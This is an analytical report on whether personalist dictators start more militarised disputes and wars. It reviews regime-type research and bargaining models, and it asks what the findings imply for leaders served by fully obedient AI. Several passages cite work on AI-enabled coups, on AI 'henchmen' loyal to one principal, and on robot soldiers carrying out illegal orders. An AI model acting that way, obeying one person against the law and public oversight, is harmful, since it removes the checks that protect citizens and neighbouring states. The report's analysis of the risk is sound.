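# Personalist dictators, war, and what their record says about leaders with obedient AI

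## What is a personalist dictatorship, and what does it have to do with obedient AI?

A personalist dictatorship is an autocracy in which one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, so that no group of insiders can reliably punish or remove him. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and the Soviet Union under Stalin are standard examples. Political scientists distinguish these regimes from party regimes, where senior party figures can replace the leader, and from military juntas, where other officers can. Personalist rulers appear to start more armed disputes than party leaders do. AI systems that faithfully carried out a leader's wishes might leave that leader, elected or not, as free of other people's judgement as Saddam was.

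*How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, counts a country as a dictatorship when its citizens do not choose their rulers in fair and reasonably competitive elections. By that measure, dictatorships govern roughly 40 percent of the world's nations, and at least one took part in every international war since 1918. Yet many dictatorships live in peace with their neighbours, and a theory that treats them all alike cannot explain why some go to war and others do not.

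Personalism is one possible explanation. CNAS (2021), a Washington security policy think tank, describes a personalist autocracy as one where neither the ruling party, if there is one, nor the security apparatus exerts independent control, so policy follows the ruler's whims. Personalism is a matter of degree, since a ruler who begins as first among equals can take over the party executive and the security services post by post. Some scholars measure it on a scale, while others sort regimes into categories, as the best-known work on war does.

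### Four types of autocracy

That work is by Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She made her argument in the article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and extended it in the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). Building on earlier work by Dan Slater, she sorts autocracies by whether insiders can punish the leader for his decisions and whether the people who matter are civilians or military officers. She calls the people who can punish a leader his domestic audience, which means the voters in a democracy, the party elite in a party regime, and the other officers in a junta.

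If there is an audience and it is civilian, Weeks calls the regime a machine. Her cases are North Vietnam and the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, whose colleagues forced him out in 1964. If the audience consists of officers and the leader is one of them, the regime is a junta, as in Argentina in the early 1980s or Japan from 1937. If there is no effective audience, the type depends only on the ruler's own background. A civilian ruler is a boss, and Weeks's cases are Saddam and Stalin. A military ruler is a strongman. Weeks codes Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, as a strongman in 1967. Idi Amin, the general who took Uganda by a coup in 1971, also fits the description. Bosses and strongmen are the personalist rulers.

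The label applies to a regime at a particular time and can change while the country's borders, army and ideology stay much the same. In an interview, Jessica Weeks of UW–Madison puts Mao among the personalist dictators and China after Mao among the machines. She divides the Soviet Union the same way at Stalin's death.

In Weeks's theory, the answers to both questions affect how likely a leader is to start a war. She argues that leaders are more careful when insiders can remove them, and that officers are more willing than civilians to treat force as an ordinary tool of policy. She therefore expects a military audience to restrain a leader less than a civilian one, and a strongman to be more willing to use force than a boss. The theory ranks strongmen as the most likely to start a conflict, followed by bosses, then juntas, then machines.

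In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book with a reply by Weeks, Alexander Downes pointed out that her types leave no place for a civilian leader who answers to soldiers. His main case is Japan, where, under the constitution of 1889, the army or navy could bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. In 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, provoked a war there against the prime minister's orders. Weeks codes Japan in that year as a machine, the type that should be most cautious. Downes argues that where a civilian leader answers to soldiers, he may lose his post for refusing to fight, so the people who can remove him push him towards war.

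Downes infers from two figures that officers must often have been a threat to civilian rulers as well as military ones. Military actors overthrew 260 of the 501 leaders whose violent or otherwise irregular removal scholars could classify, while juntas account for only about 14 percent of the years of authoritarian rule between 1946 and 1999. This evidence is only suggestive, since the 501 include leaders of every kind of government and some of those overthrown were surely strongmen.

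Downes also disputes the case of Nasser. He prefers the political scientist Risa Brooks's account, in which Nasser was in a fierce contest for power with his own military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who sent troops into Sinai in 1967 without consulting him. Nasser stayed in office after the defeat that followed, as Weeks's theory would predict for a strongman, but on this account he had not been giving all the orders. A ruler can be hard to remove without controlling his army, and that distinction matters when considering leaders with obedient AI.

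### Stopping a decision and punishing it

Other people can check a leader before or after a decision takes effect. Beforehand, a legislature can withhold the money, a minister can decline to sign, or a general can refuse to pass on the order. Afterwards, they can punish the leader by removing, imprisoning or killing him. Argentina's generals removed Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of the junta, days after the country lost the Falklands War in June 1982, but Saddam stayed in power after his army's defeat in Kuwait in 1991.

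Research on autocracies and war explains leaders' restraint mainly by their fear of being punished afterward. Weeks's central claim is that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader accountable for his foreign policy, and that leaders who know this avoid disputes they are not confident of winning. Insiders don't need to veto a war for this to work, because the leader avoids it himself if he expects to suffer personally for a defeat.

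The same reasoning applies to threats. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic punishment a leader faces for making a threat and then backing down. Many had assumed that leaders faced substantial audience costs only in democracies. Weeks's earlier article, *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), disputes this. Two of the conditions it names are that domestic groups can and will coordinate to punish the leader, and that they disapprove of backing down. The first is hard to meet, because officials who each dislike a war are no danger to a ruler if none of them dares to speak to the others.

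According to Geddes and colleagues, officers can credibly threaten to oust a military ruler who ignores them because arms and men are spread across many of them. This gives him reason to consult them on major decisions. But the officers must also be able to promise him support if he does. A factionalised or undisciplined officer corps cannot make that promise, because its senior officers do not control their juniors and cannot rule out a rogue coup. A dictator who faces such a corps has less reason to ask its opinion.

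The two kinds of constraint are connected in practice, because officers get a hearing before the decision only if they could remove the ruler after it. But they depend on different people. To stop a decision beforehand, a person has to be part of the chain that carries it out and be there on the day. To punish it afterwards, people need only survive, find one another and have some means of reaching the leader. A government could replace every soldier in the chain and still leave a party committee able to vote its leader out, provided the new forces respected the vote.

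### What obedient AI means

In this report, obedient AI means AI systems that reliably do what a particular leader wants, whether or not anyone else approves. The idea starts from a definition in AI safety research by Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such a system to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to do the same.

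Christiano meant this notion to be narrow. It covers what the system is trying to do, not how much it knows or how capable it is. If it buys apples because it wrongly believes that H likes apples, when H prefers oranges, it is still aligned. Knowing H better would make it more useful but not more aligned. Christiano also concedes that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear how words such as "intention" apply to an AI system, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. Obedient AI has to succeed as well as try, so it must be more than aligned in his sense. A dictator would have little use for robot soldiers that tried to follow orders but failed.

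Christiano's definition also leaves open who H is. It separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is, and it applies whether H is a shopkeeper or a head of state. Engineers could solve the alignment problem in this sense without settling whose wishes the systems would serve. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if people learn to align AI systems, they could align them to one person or a few people instead of something broader, such as the good of society.

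An AI system that serves a leader personally is different from one that serves the state. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. A system that served the office would take its orders from the winner on the day the term ended, while one that served the president personally would keep obeying him. During an ordinary term, people might not be able to tell the two systems apart, because the same person gives the orders in both cases.

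Serving the person also differs from serving the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the argument to government and calls the alternative "AI henchmen", meaning agents trained to be loyal to their principal, with no built-in constraint to follow the law. A human henchman may hesitate for fear of prison, a fear that an AI agent does not innately have. A law-following system would refuse an illegal order but not a reckless one that the law allowed, and a head of state can often lawfully order an attack.

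An AI system that served the public would instead have to weigh what millions of people want, including those who want the leader gone, and somebody would have to decide how to do that. An AI system built on any of these designs would not fully obey a leader.

Complete obedience also doesn't come about by itself. Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, established rules and ethical norms, especially in the military and government, where scrutiny will be greatest. It worries that leaders will push for systems that obey them instead, and will sometimes win. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a confrontation with a rival. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Forethought wrote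 in April 2025 that the dangers it describes depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time.

### The inference from dictators to AI

The research on dictators suggests an argument about obedient AI. Personalist rulers are prone to war because nobody can check them. Obedient AI would leave any leader unchecked, so any leader who had it would become prone to war, whether he came to power through an election, a party or a coup.

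There seems to be no study that tests this directly, and there could hardly be one yet, since no leader has had AI of this kind. Weeks's work concerns human soldiers, officials and party men. Forethought's report is mainly about how a small group might seize power, and has much less to say about how often such a group would then fight its neighbours. The step from one to the other is an inference, and it holds only if several separate claims are true:

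1. Personalist rulers do start more conflicts than leaders who answer to a party or to fellow officers, and the difference is not a product of how scholars sort regimes.
2. The missing punishment is what causes the difference. Weeks herself offers a second cause alongside it: personalist regimes tend to bring to power people whose personal traits make them readier to use force. Political scientists call a pattern that arises in this way a selection effect.
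3. Obedient AI would free a leader from the people who can punish him afterwards, as well as from those who could refuse an order beforehand.
4. The other handicaps of personalist rule would carry over to a leader with obedient AI, or would not matter. Such rulers often get poor information from frightened subordinates, and many weaken their own armies to guard against coups.
5. A leader who rose through elections or a party would behave, once nobody could punish him, much as a personalist dictator does.
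6. A greater readiness to start disputes would lead to more wars. Most of the evidence concerns militarised disputes, meaning explicit threats, displays or uses of force by one state against another, and most of these never become wars. Hein Goemans, another of the reviewers in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, remarks that one state is enough to start a dispute but a war takes two.

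## Do personalist rulers start more conflicts than juntas and party regimes?

Personalist rulers start many more militarised disputes than party regimes do, a result several groups of researchers have found with different methods. Whether they start more than juntas is much less clear. In the most influential study the gap between them is small, and under a stricter test juntas start slightly more. There have been too few wars since 1946 to rank the three kinds of regime by how often they start wars with any confidence.

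### How Weeks compared regimes

The influential study is Weeks's 2012 article, *Strongmen and Straw Men*. For every year from 1946 to 1999, Weeks paired states and recorded whether one started a militarised dispute against the other, meaning it was the first to threaten or use force. Each pair appears twice a year, once in each direction, so Iraq's behaviour towards Kuwait in 1975 is one observation and Kuwait's towards Iraq is another. Political scientists call these directed dyads. Her basic model has 901,540 observations.

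Most of these pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. A 2024 study with a similar design, described below, estimates that in an average pair, the chance of one state starting a dispute with the other is about 15 in 100,000 per year. Even if regime type doubled that risk, it would still be negligible. In practice, the effect matters for pairs that already have a reason to quarrel, such as neighbours with a disputed border. Studying pairs let Weeks account for the balance of power between two states, their alliances, their trade and the distance between them. A simple count of the disputes each country started would mix the effects of these factors with the effect of its type of government.

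The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Saddam's Iraq supplies one observation for every other country in each year of his rule, and all of them depend on one man's decisions. The data include far fewer separate personalist regimes than observations, so a handful of unusually aggressive rulers can change the result.

Weeks measured how free each leader was from constraints with an index of eight yes/no questions. She classed a regime as personalist if more than half of the answers were yes. The share of yes answers is close to zero or one for most regimes, so moving the cutoff slightly would reclassify few of them. Some non-democracies fitted none of her four types and went into a residual group. She compared all the non-democratic groups with democracies.

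### The size of the differences

Weeks used logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes. It produces a coefficient for each regime type, and raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of that coefficient gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of starting a dispute are twice those of the baseline. Because disputes are this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the risk.

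The coefficients in the table come from her model with the full set of controls. The last column gives each type's odds divided by those of a party regime.

| Regime type | Coefficient | Odds relative to a democracy | Odds relative to a party regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party regime (machine) | −0.459 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Junta | 0.515 | 1.67 | 2.65 |
| Boss (civilian personalist) | 0.649 | 1.91 | 3.03 |
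| Strongman (military personalist) | 0.832 | 2.30 | 3.64 |

The regime types rank in the order Weeks's theory predicted, but the gaps between them are very uneven. The largest is between party regimes and the other autocracies. A boss has about three times a party regime's odds of starting a conflict, and a strongman has more than three and a half times. A boss's odds are only about 14 percent higher than a junta's, and a strongman's are about 37 percent higher.

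Party regimes even rank below democracies here, but Weeks concludes only that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences are no more belligerent overall than democracies. That was still surprising to researchers who had mostly divided the world into democracies and the rest.

Weeks illustrates the differences with a simulated case, Iraq facing Kuwait, a pair for which the risk is high enough for the type of government to matter. If a democratic Iraq started a dispute with Kuwait in 5 percent of years, a figure invented for this example, Weeks's coefficients would imply about 3 percent for Iraq under a party regime, 8 percent under a junta, 9 percent under a boss and 11 percent under a strongman. If each year were independent, the chance of at least one dispute in ten years would be about 28 percent under a party regime, 57 percent under a junta, 62 percent under a boss and 68 percent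 under a strongman. The difference between a party regime and a junta is much larger than the difference between a junta and either type of dictator.

The comparison with democracies bears most directly on elected leaders with obedient AI. If the coefficients measured only the effect of removing the people who can punish a leader, an elected leader's odds of starting a dispute would about double once voters could no longer punish him. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and bosses and elected presidents differ in many other ways.

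### Comparing each pair with itself

Countries that end up with personalist rulers may have had more enemies to begin with. Controls for distance, power and alliances account for only part of this. They may miss a badly drawn colonial border, or a feud that began a century before the current regime.

Weeks therefore ran a second version of the analysis with fixed effects. This method compares Argentina's conduct towards Britain when officers ruled with its conduct towards Britain when they did not, rather than comparing Argentina with Sweden. Anything about the pair that stayed the same, such as the location of the Falkland Islands, drops out of the comparison.

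Juntas now rank ahead of both kinds of personalist ruler. Their odds of starting a dispute are about 57 percent higher than those of democracies (coefficient 0.449), compared with about 38 percent higher for bosses (0.321) and 33 percent higher for strongmen (0.287). The odds for juntas are about 14 percent above those for bosses. The strongman coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

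The estimate for juntas fell only slightly, from 0.515 to 0.449, while the estimate for bosses fell by half and the one for strongmen by about two thirds. Much of the apparent belligerence of personalist rulers therefore reflects lasting features of the pairs of states involved, which matters for judging whether missing checks cause it.

Fixed effects also have drawbacks. Pairs that never had a dispute don't contribute to the estimates, and neither do states that kept the same kind of regime for the whole period. The great majority of pairs fall into one of these two groups, so the estimates rest on far fewer cases, mostly states that changed their form of government and had at least one dispute. Regimes also tend to change during upheavals, when a country may be more dangerous or more vulnerable to its neighbours for other reasons. The second set of numbers is therefore not necessarily more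 accurate than the first.

But no reading of the two sets supports the claim that personalist rulers clearly start more disputes than juntas. People who cite Weeks for the view that one-man rule is uniquely dangerous leave out the juntas.

### What earlier researchers found

A decade before Weeks, *Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry, 2002) also sorted autocracies by type, using Barbara Geddes's division into personalist, military and single-party regimes. It tested whether dictatorships of the same type keep the peace with one another, as democracies are known to do. It found that no two personalist dictators and no two military regimes had gone to war with each other since 1945. However, these pairs were no less likely than mixed pairs to have militarised disputes.

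The absence of wars between personalist dictators is weaker evidence than it sounds, because wars between states are so rare that many groupings of countries have none, and few pairs of personalist dictators share a border. Disputes are far more common, and pairs of personalist dictators had them about as often as other pairs of countries.

Peceny and colleagues also found that disputes were more likely between a democracy and a personalist dictatorship than between other pairs of states. They thought this was because democracies were especially likely to challenge personalist dictators. Their data couldn't show this, because it recorded which states had a dispute but not who started it.

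Reiter and Stam (2003) addressed that gap in *Identifying the Culprit*. They redid the analysis with directed pairs, the design that Weeks later used, and confirmed that pairs of a personalist regime and a democracy are unusually prone to disputes. They found that personalist regimes were more likely to challenge democracies, but not the other way round. In their reply, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) accepted that directed data were needed and examined pairs of a single-party regime and a personalist one. They found that single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes against personalist dictatorships.

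Later research extended the comparison to more of Geddes's types and found that single-party regimes were less likely to start disputes with many other kinds of autocracy, and less likely to be targets of them. Personalist regimes were more likely both to start disputes and to be targets. Their being targeted more often complicates the picture of the aggressive dictator, because a ruler whom others often threaten may strike first in expectation of an attack. A count of who started each dispute would still attribute it to him. Fixed effects deal with this only if the threat was constant.

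The sharpest disagreement with Weeks came from Brian Lai and Dan Slater, though Weeks built on Slater's earlier work. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* (Mukhametov 2026) summarises their 2006 argument that military regimes start more conflicts than single-party regimes because they have weaker institutions at home. A party can bind supporters to the regime through its branches, its patronage and its control of careers. Officers who recently seized power have little of this, so they use foreign policy to secure loyalty. On this account, whether a regime rests on a party or an army matters more than whether one man dominates it.

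Weeks's estimates match Lai and Slater's account of juntas, whose odds of starting a dispute are more than two and a half times those of party regimes. The two accounts differ on bosses, civilian personalist rulers such as Saddam. He had a ruling party behind him, so if the party is what makes a regime peaceful, his Iraq should have behaved much like other party states. But in Weeks's data, bosses have three times the odds of party regimes, about the same as military rulers. This counts against a theory based on the army alone, as long as the index correctly identifies regimes where the party had become the leader's instrument.

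Location, rather than juntas' institutions, may also explain part of the link between military rule and conflict. Officers are more likely to take and hold power in countries with territorial enemies, and such countries have more disputes whoever governs them. The junta coefficient held up better than the others in Weeks's fixed-effects test, which suggests that location does not explain the whole link. But that test would not rule out the effect of a threat that rises and falls over time and brings officers to power as it rises.

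### Re-running the numbers

Weeks published her data, so others can check how the results change under different analytical choices. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online textbook that teaches students to test theories of conflict, does this informally, without a journal's peer review. It combines Weeks's regime types with records of who started disputes between 1945 and 1999, and analyzes each country in each year without considering whom it was facing.

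The raw rates partly match Weeks's account. Strongmen and bosses start disputes most often, democracies least often, and juntas and party regimes fall in the middle. Unlike in Weeks's account, party regimes are not the most peaceful, probably because the raw rates don't adjust for power and distance as Weeks's controls do. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were party regimes, and both were great powers with many neighbours.

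The author then combined regime type with an estimate of each leader's personal willingness to use force, to see in which regimes more willing leaders had more disputes. The likelihood of a dispute rose markedly with the leader's willingness under party regimes and bosses, but hardly changed under juntas, strongmen and democracies. He concluded that civilian dictatorships are the ones that fail to restrain their leaders, which contradicts Weeks on party regimes and on strongmen.

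This result doesn't overturn hers, because it measures how much the leader's temperament matters within each type of regime and gives little information about how many disputes each type starts on average. Strongmen could start many disputes whatever their temperament, and the line for them would then be flat at a high level, which is hardly evidence of restraint. Strongmen and junta leaders also tend to score high on willingness, which leaves few cautious ones for comparison. The model includes no measure of power, alliances or distance, and the author says that an analysis of directed pairs with such controls might give different results.

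Still, the finding about party regimes is awkward for Weeks's theory, under which senior party figures should restrain hawkish leaders in particular. If a hawk at the head of a party regime does start more disputes than a dove would, then either the party's check is weaker than she thinks or it works mainly by keeping hawks from reaching the top. The chapter is too rough to show which.

Better measures of personalism would help settle the question about juntas. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright used historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate three scores: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Each score can change from year to year, and a regime can be high on more than one. Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, had both a dominant party and a dominant ruler, but a classification with exclusive types would put it in only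 one category. Scores that change within a regime would also give a fixed-effects analysis much more variation to use. It could compare a ruler's early years, when he still had to bargain with colleagues, with the years after he had got rid of them.

The 2024 study of nuclear latency uses a personalism score instead of a category, though the score is Weeks's own. A latent state could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. The study counts a state as latent once it operates at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. Across directed pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, latent states were about 40 percent more likely than others to start a dispute, with the yearly probability rising from 0.00015 to 0.00021 for an average pair.

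Latency increased how often states started disputes, and the increase was larger in states with higher personalism scores. This also held with fixed effects. The effect was statistically detectable only when the score was above about 0.66 out of 1, and then only at the 10 percent level. Personalist regimes were also more likely to seek the technology, with a predicted probability of 9.9 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for other regimes.

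This result is suggestive for obedient AI because it concerns what happens when leaders with and without checks gain a new military capability. The capability was associated with more aggression mainly where nobody could restrain the ruler. But the study doesn't separate juntas from party regimes, so it can't help with the comparison most in doubt. It also uses Weeks's index and covers most of the same period, so it isn't independent support for her findings. And fewer than thirty states have ever been latent, so there are few personalist cases, including Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990.

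### Disputes are not wars

All the estimates so far concern militarised disputes, most of which never become wars. The Correlates of War project, whose data most of these researchers use, classifies a conflict as an interstate war only if it involves sustained fighting between regular armed forces and at least 1,000 deaths in battle.

The project also uses a different rule to decide who started a war. The initiator is the state whose forces made the first substantial attack. In 1967 Egypt displayed force by sending troops into Sinai, but Israel attacked first, so by this rule Israel started the war. A personalist ruler who provokes his neighbours into attacking him will look like the aggressor in the data on disputes but the target in the data on wars.

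Mukhametov listed 38 interstate wars between 1946 and 2007 and looked up what kind of regime had started each. Under Geddes, Wright and Frantz's classification, democracies started 32 percent of them, party regimes 29 percent, personalist regimes 18 percent, military regimes 16 percent and monarchies 5 percent.

Mukhametov concludes that personalist dictatorships typically start more wars than military governments do. But the difference is only about one war, since personalist dictatorships started 18 percent of the 38 wars, or about seven, and military governments started 16 percent, or about six. Party regimes started more than either, with about eleven. These figures are shares of the total, not rates, so they don't necessarily contradict Weeks's findings. Party regimes such as the Soviet Union tend to last for decades, and a type of regime that governs more countries for longer can start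 more wars even if each of its leaders is cautious. A fair comparison would divide each number by the years that type was in power, which Mukhametov doesn't do. He also doesn't control for anything else, which would be difficult with 38 cases.

The counts depend heavily on who classifies the regimes. Mukhametov describes eleven wars that at least one data set attributes to military rulers. The data sets agree on the type of regime for only five of them, and he disputes one of those. North Korea in 1950 is a military dictatorship in one classification and a personalist regime in another. North Vietnam, which appears twice in his list, is classified as either a military dictatorship or a party regime, and Weeks treats it as a model party regime.

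He then reclassifies some of the cases, separating military dictatorships, his term for rule by a single officer, from juntas, which govern collectively. His military dictators are close to Weeks's strongmen. He counts Pakistan under Ayub Khan in 1965, Egypt under Nasser in 1969 and Syria under Hafez al-Assad in 1973 as one-man regimes, although Geddes and colleagues had classed them as military. He moves El Salvador in 1969 to the party group because its president had won a direct election with 54.4 percent of the vote. He finds that a true junta started only one of the wars on his list, the Falklands War.

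With these changes, the number of wars started by personalist rulers rises from about seven to ten, while party regimes have twelve. The number started by juntas falls from six to one, or to two if Pakistan's 1971 war is still counted as a junta's. Mukhametov leaves that war out of his final list. A disagreement about how to label four or five governments therefore turns a near tie between personalist rulers and juntas into a lead of at least five to one for personalist rulers.

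Juntas account for about 14 percent of the years of authoritarian rule between 1946 and 1999, according to the figure Downes used in the roundtable on Weeks's book. Autocracies started about 26 of Mukhametov's 38 wars, so as a rough estimate, juntas would have started three or four if they were as warlike as the average autocracy. They started one or two, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and Mukhametov may define juntas more narrowly than Weeks does.

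If the difference is real, it fits an older argument by the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, which Mukhametov revives. Andreski held that military rulers use their armies mainly against opponents at home, and that an army busy with policing becomes less able to fight abroad. A junta in that position could still send a patrol boat or issue a threat, but would be reluctant to invade. This would reconcile Weeks's finding that juntas start about as many disputes as personalist rulers with Mukhametov's finding that they start hardly any wars, though neither Weeks nor Mukhametov tests the explanation.

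Mukhametov also found that every war a military ruler began involved a territorial dispute. Pakistan wanted Kashmir, Argentina wanted the Falklands, and Egypt and Syria wanted to regain the land Israel had taken in 1967. Idi Amin claimed the Kagera Salient, a strip of Tanzania, though Mukhametov allows that this may have been a pretext. Even a ruler whom nobody can restrain seems to need a dispute, or at least a pretext, to start a war.

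## Why would a leader who cannot be punished be readier to fight?

A leader whom nobody can punish can risk lives and money in a war with little loss to himself. Bargaining models from economics and political science only partly support the idea that this makes him readier to fight. If a leader doesn't care about the lives and money lost in a war, fewer peaceful deals are acceptable to both sides, but some remain. War becomes likely when he also gains something personally from fighting, or when he has to guess how much the other side will concede. And people who can punish a leader for losing a war can also punish him for backing down, so a leader they can't punish might sometimes be more peaceful.

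### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when they know war is costly. Both sides in a war would have done better to agree on its outcome beforehand and save the lives and money they spent on fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such an agreement. It isn't enough that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, because if they agreed about the odds, a settlement could have given each what it expected from the war plus a share of the savings.

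In Fearon's example, two people must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, the $50 they can expect to win minus the $20 cost. Both therefore prefer to settle if the split gives each of them between $31 and $69. Political scientists call this set of settlements the bargaining range.

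Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, the prize is worth 1, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB. A will accept any share of the prize above p − cA, and B will concede any share below p + cB. The range of deals that both prefer to war has width cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result depends on three assumptions: both sides know there is one true probability of victory, neither leader likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thought few leaders had been such gamblers, with Hitler a possible exception. He also doubted that many prizes are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. That leaves two main reasons why rational states fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to lie about it, or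 they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

Fearon treated each state as a single actor that bears all the losses from its wars. He thought leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses were "very important empirically", but he left them out of his analysis. Personalist rulers may be such leaders.

### A leader who feels only part of the cost

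This example uses invented numbers to add such a leader to Fearon's model. Two countries dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is worth 40 on average to each country, so the rival will concede up to 60 to avoid it. A leader who shared fully in his country's gains and losses would accept anything above 40, so the two sides could agree on any share for his country between 40 and 60.

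Now suppose that the leader feels only a share k of his side's cost, and that he gets a private gain b from fighting, whatever the result. He will accept a settlement only if it gives him at least

50 − 10k + b.

With k = 1 and b = 0, this minimum is 40, the same as his country's. If he feels only a fifth of the cost (k = 0.2), it rises to 48, and the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 20 to 12. Even if he felt none of the cost, his minimum would be 50, and the rival would still concede up to 60. Indifference to cost can never close the range by itself, because the rival will still concede something to avoid its own losses.

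A private gain can leave no deal that both leaders would accept, even when both are rational and know everything about each other. With k = 0.2 and b = 15, the leader will accept no less than 63, which is more than the rival will concede.

An authoritarian leader may gain privately from war by keeping a disproportionate share of what his country wins, or may value the recognition and power that victory brings (Jackson and Morelli, *Political Bias and War*, 2007). Generals may benefit from keeping their troops occupied. Leaders in democracies can also gain privately, since a war may make it easier to win re-election or bring profits to their friends' companies.

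A leader could be just as ready to fight without stealing anything. Suppose each country already holds half of the prize, and the leader feels a loss only 40 percent as strongly as a gain of the same size. An even chance of winning the other half is worth 25 to him, while an even chance of losing his own half feels like a loss of only 10. The difference of 15 has the same effect as a private gain of 15, so his minimum is again 63. A ruler who expects to stay in power whether or not he loses a province could easily weigh gains and losses this way. This is probably the clearest reason freedom from punishment could lead to war.

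Jackson and Morelli measure this kind of distortion with a ratio they call political bias, which is the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 is unbiased and weighs a war as his country would. They prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided the recipient can be relied on to keep the peace afterwards. If either leader is biased enough, there may be no such payment.

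In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have equal wealth and even odds of winning. A war destroys 10 percent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A leader whose bias is above 1.5 would attack if nobody paid him not to. An unbiased opponent can buy him off if the leader's bias is at most 3. But Jackson and Morelli's formula implies that if both leaders are equally biased, no payment can prevent war once their bias passes 1.5. Two moderately biased leaders can therefore be more dangerous than one strongly biased leader facing an unbiased one. The record doesn't clearly support this, since pairs of personalist dictators have had disputes only about as often as other pairs.

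Citizens may also prefer a leader who is biased towards war. In Jackson and Morelli's example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 from an unbiased opponent without fighting, so its citizens are better off than they would be under a leader who shared their view of war. When such payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and shows that a country able to select its leader always picks one biased towards war. When the countries are uncertain about future gains from war, this choice can lead to a war that neither country's citizens wanted.

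### Guessing what the rival will accept

So far we have assumed that the leader knows exactly how much the rival would concede. In practice he has to guess, and a leader who suffers little from a wrong guess will demand more.

Suppose the prize is still 100 and the odds are still even, but war would cost the rival anything from 0 to 20, with every value equally likely. Only the rival knows this cost. The leader makes one final demand, x, and the rival must accept it or fight. A war would cost the leader personally c.

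1. If the rival accepts, it keeps 100 − x. If it fights, it gets 50 minus its cost on average. It therefore fights when its cost is less than x − 50.
2. Call this amount d, the part of the demand above an even split. Since the rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, the chance of war is d/20.
3. The leader gets 50 + d if the rival accepts and 50 − c on average if it fights. His expected result is (1 − d/20)(50 + d) + (d/20)(50 − c), which simplifies to 50 + d − d²/20 − cd/20.
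4. This is greatest when 1 − d/10 − c/20 = 0, so his best choice is d = 10 − c/2.
5. Dividing by 20 gives the chance of war, (1 − c/20)/2.

A leader who bears the full cost of 10 demands 55 points and faces a 25 percent chance of war. A leader who bears a cost of only 2 demands 59 and faces a 45 percent chance. Both would rather the rival accepted, but the second is more willing to risk a refusal for four more points.

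A private gain from war works like a negative cost. If the leader bears a cost of 2 and gains 15 from fighting, the leader's net cost, c, is −13.

| Leader | Lowest share he would accept | Final demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the full cost of 10 | 40 | 55 | 25% |
| Bears a cost of 2 | 48 | 59 | 45% |
| Bears a cost of 2 and gains 15 from war | 63 | 66.5 | 82.5% |

The percentages depend on the invented numbers and on the rule that the leader makes a single demand, whereas real crises allow counter-offers. But Fearon proves a general version of the result for a wide range of assumptions about how much the rival has to lose from fighting, and there too the risk of war rises as the leader has less to lose. AI forces that made wars cheaper to fight could reduce his losses further.

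The leader's own public might hardly notice the extra risk. If the country bears the full cost of 10 under both leaders, its expected result is 51.25 under the one who feels all of that cost and 50.45 under the one who feels a fifth. The second leader nearly doubles the chance of war, but the larger share from successful demands almost makes up for it. In this example, most of the harm from his recklessness falls on the other country.

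He could ask the rival how much it would concede. But a rival that would give way has reason to claim that it would fight, so he would learn little from its answer. Fearon illustrates this with July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster from St. Petersburg and gave such warnings little weight.

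A leader can also have trouble getting others to believe his promises. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use them to press for more. Both sides may have wanted to avoid the war that followed. Fearon attributes the problem to the lack of any authority that could hold states to their agreements, and it affects democracies too. But a leader whose colleagues could punish him for breaking a treaty would have at least one reason to keep it, and Stalin's colleagues could not punish him.

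### Do personalist rulers get away with losing?

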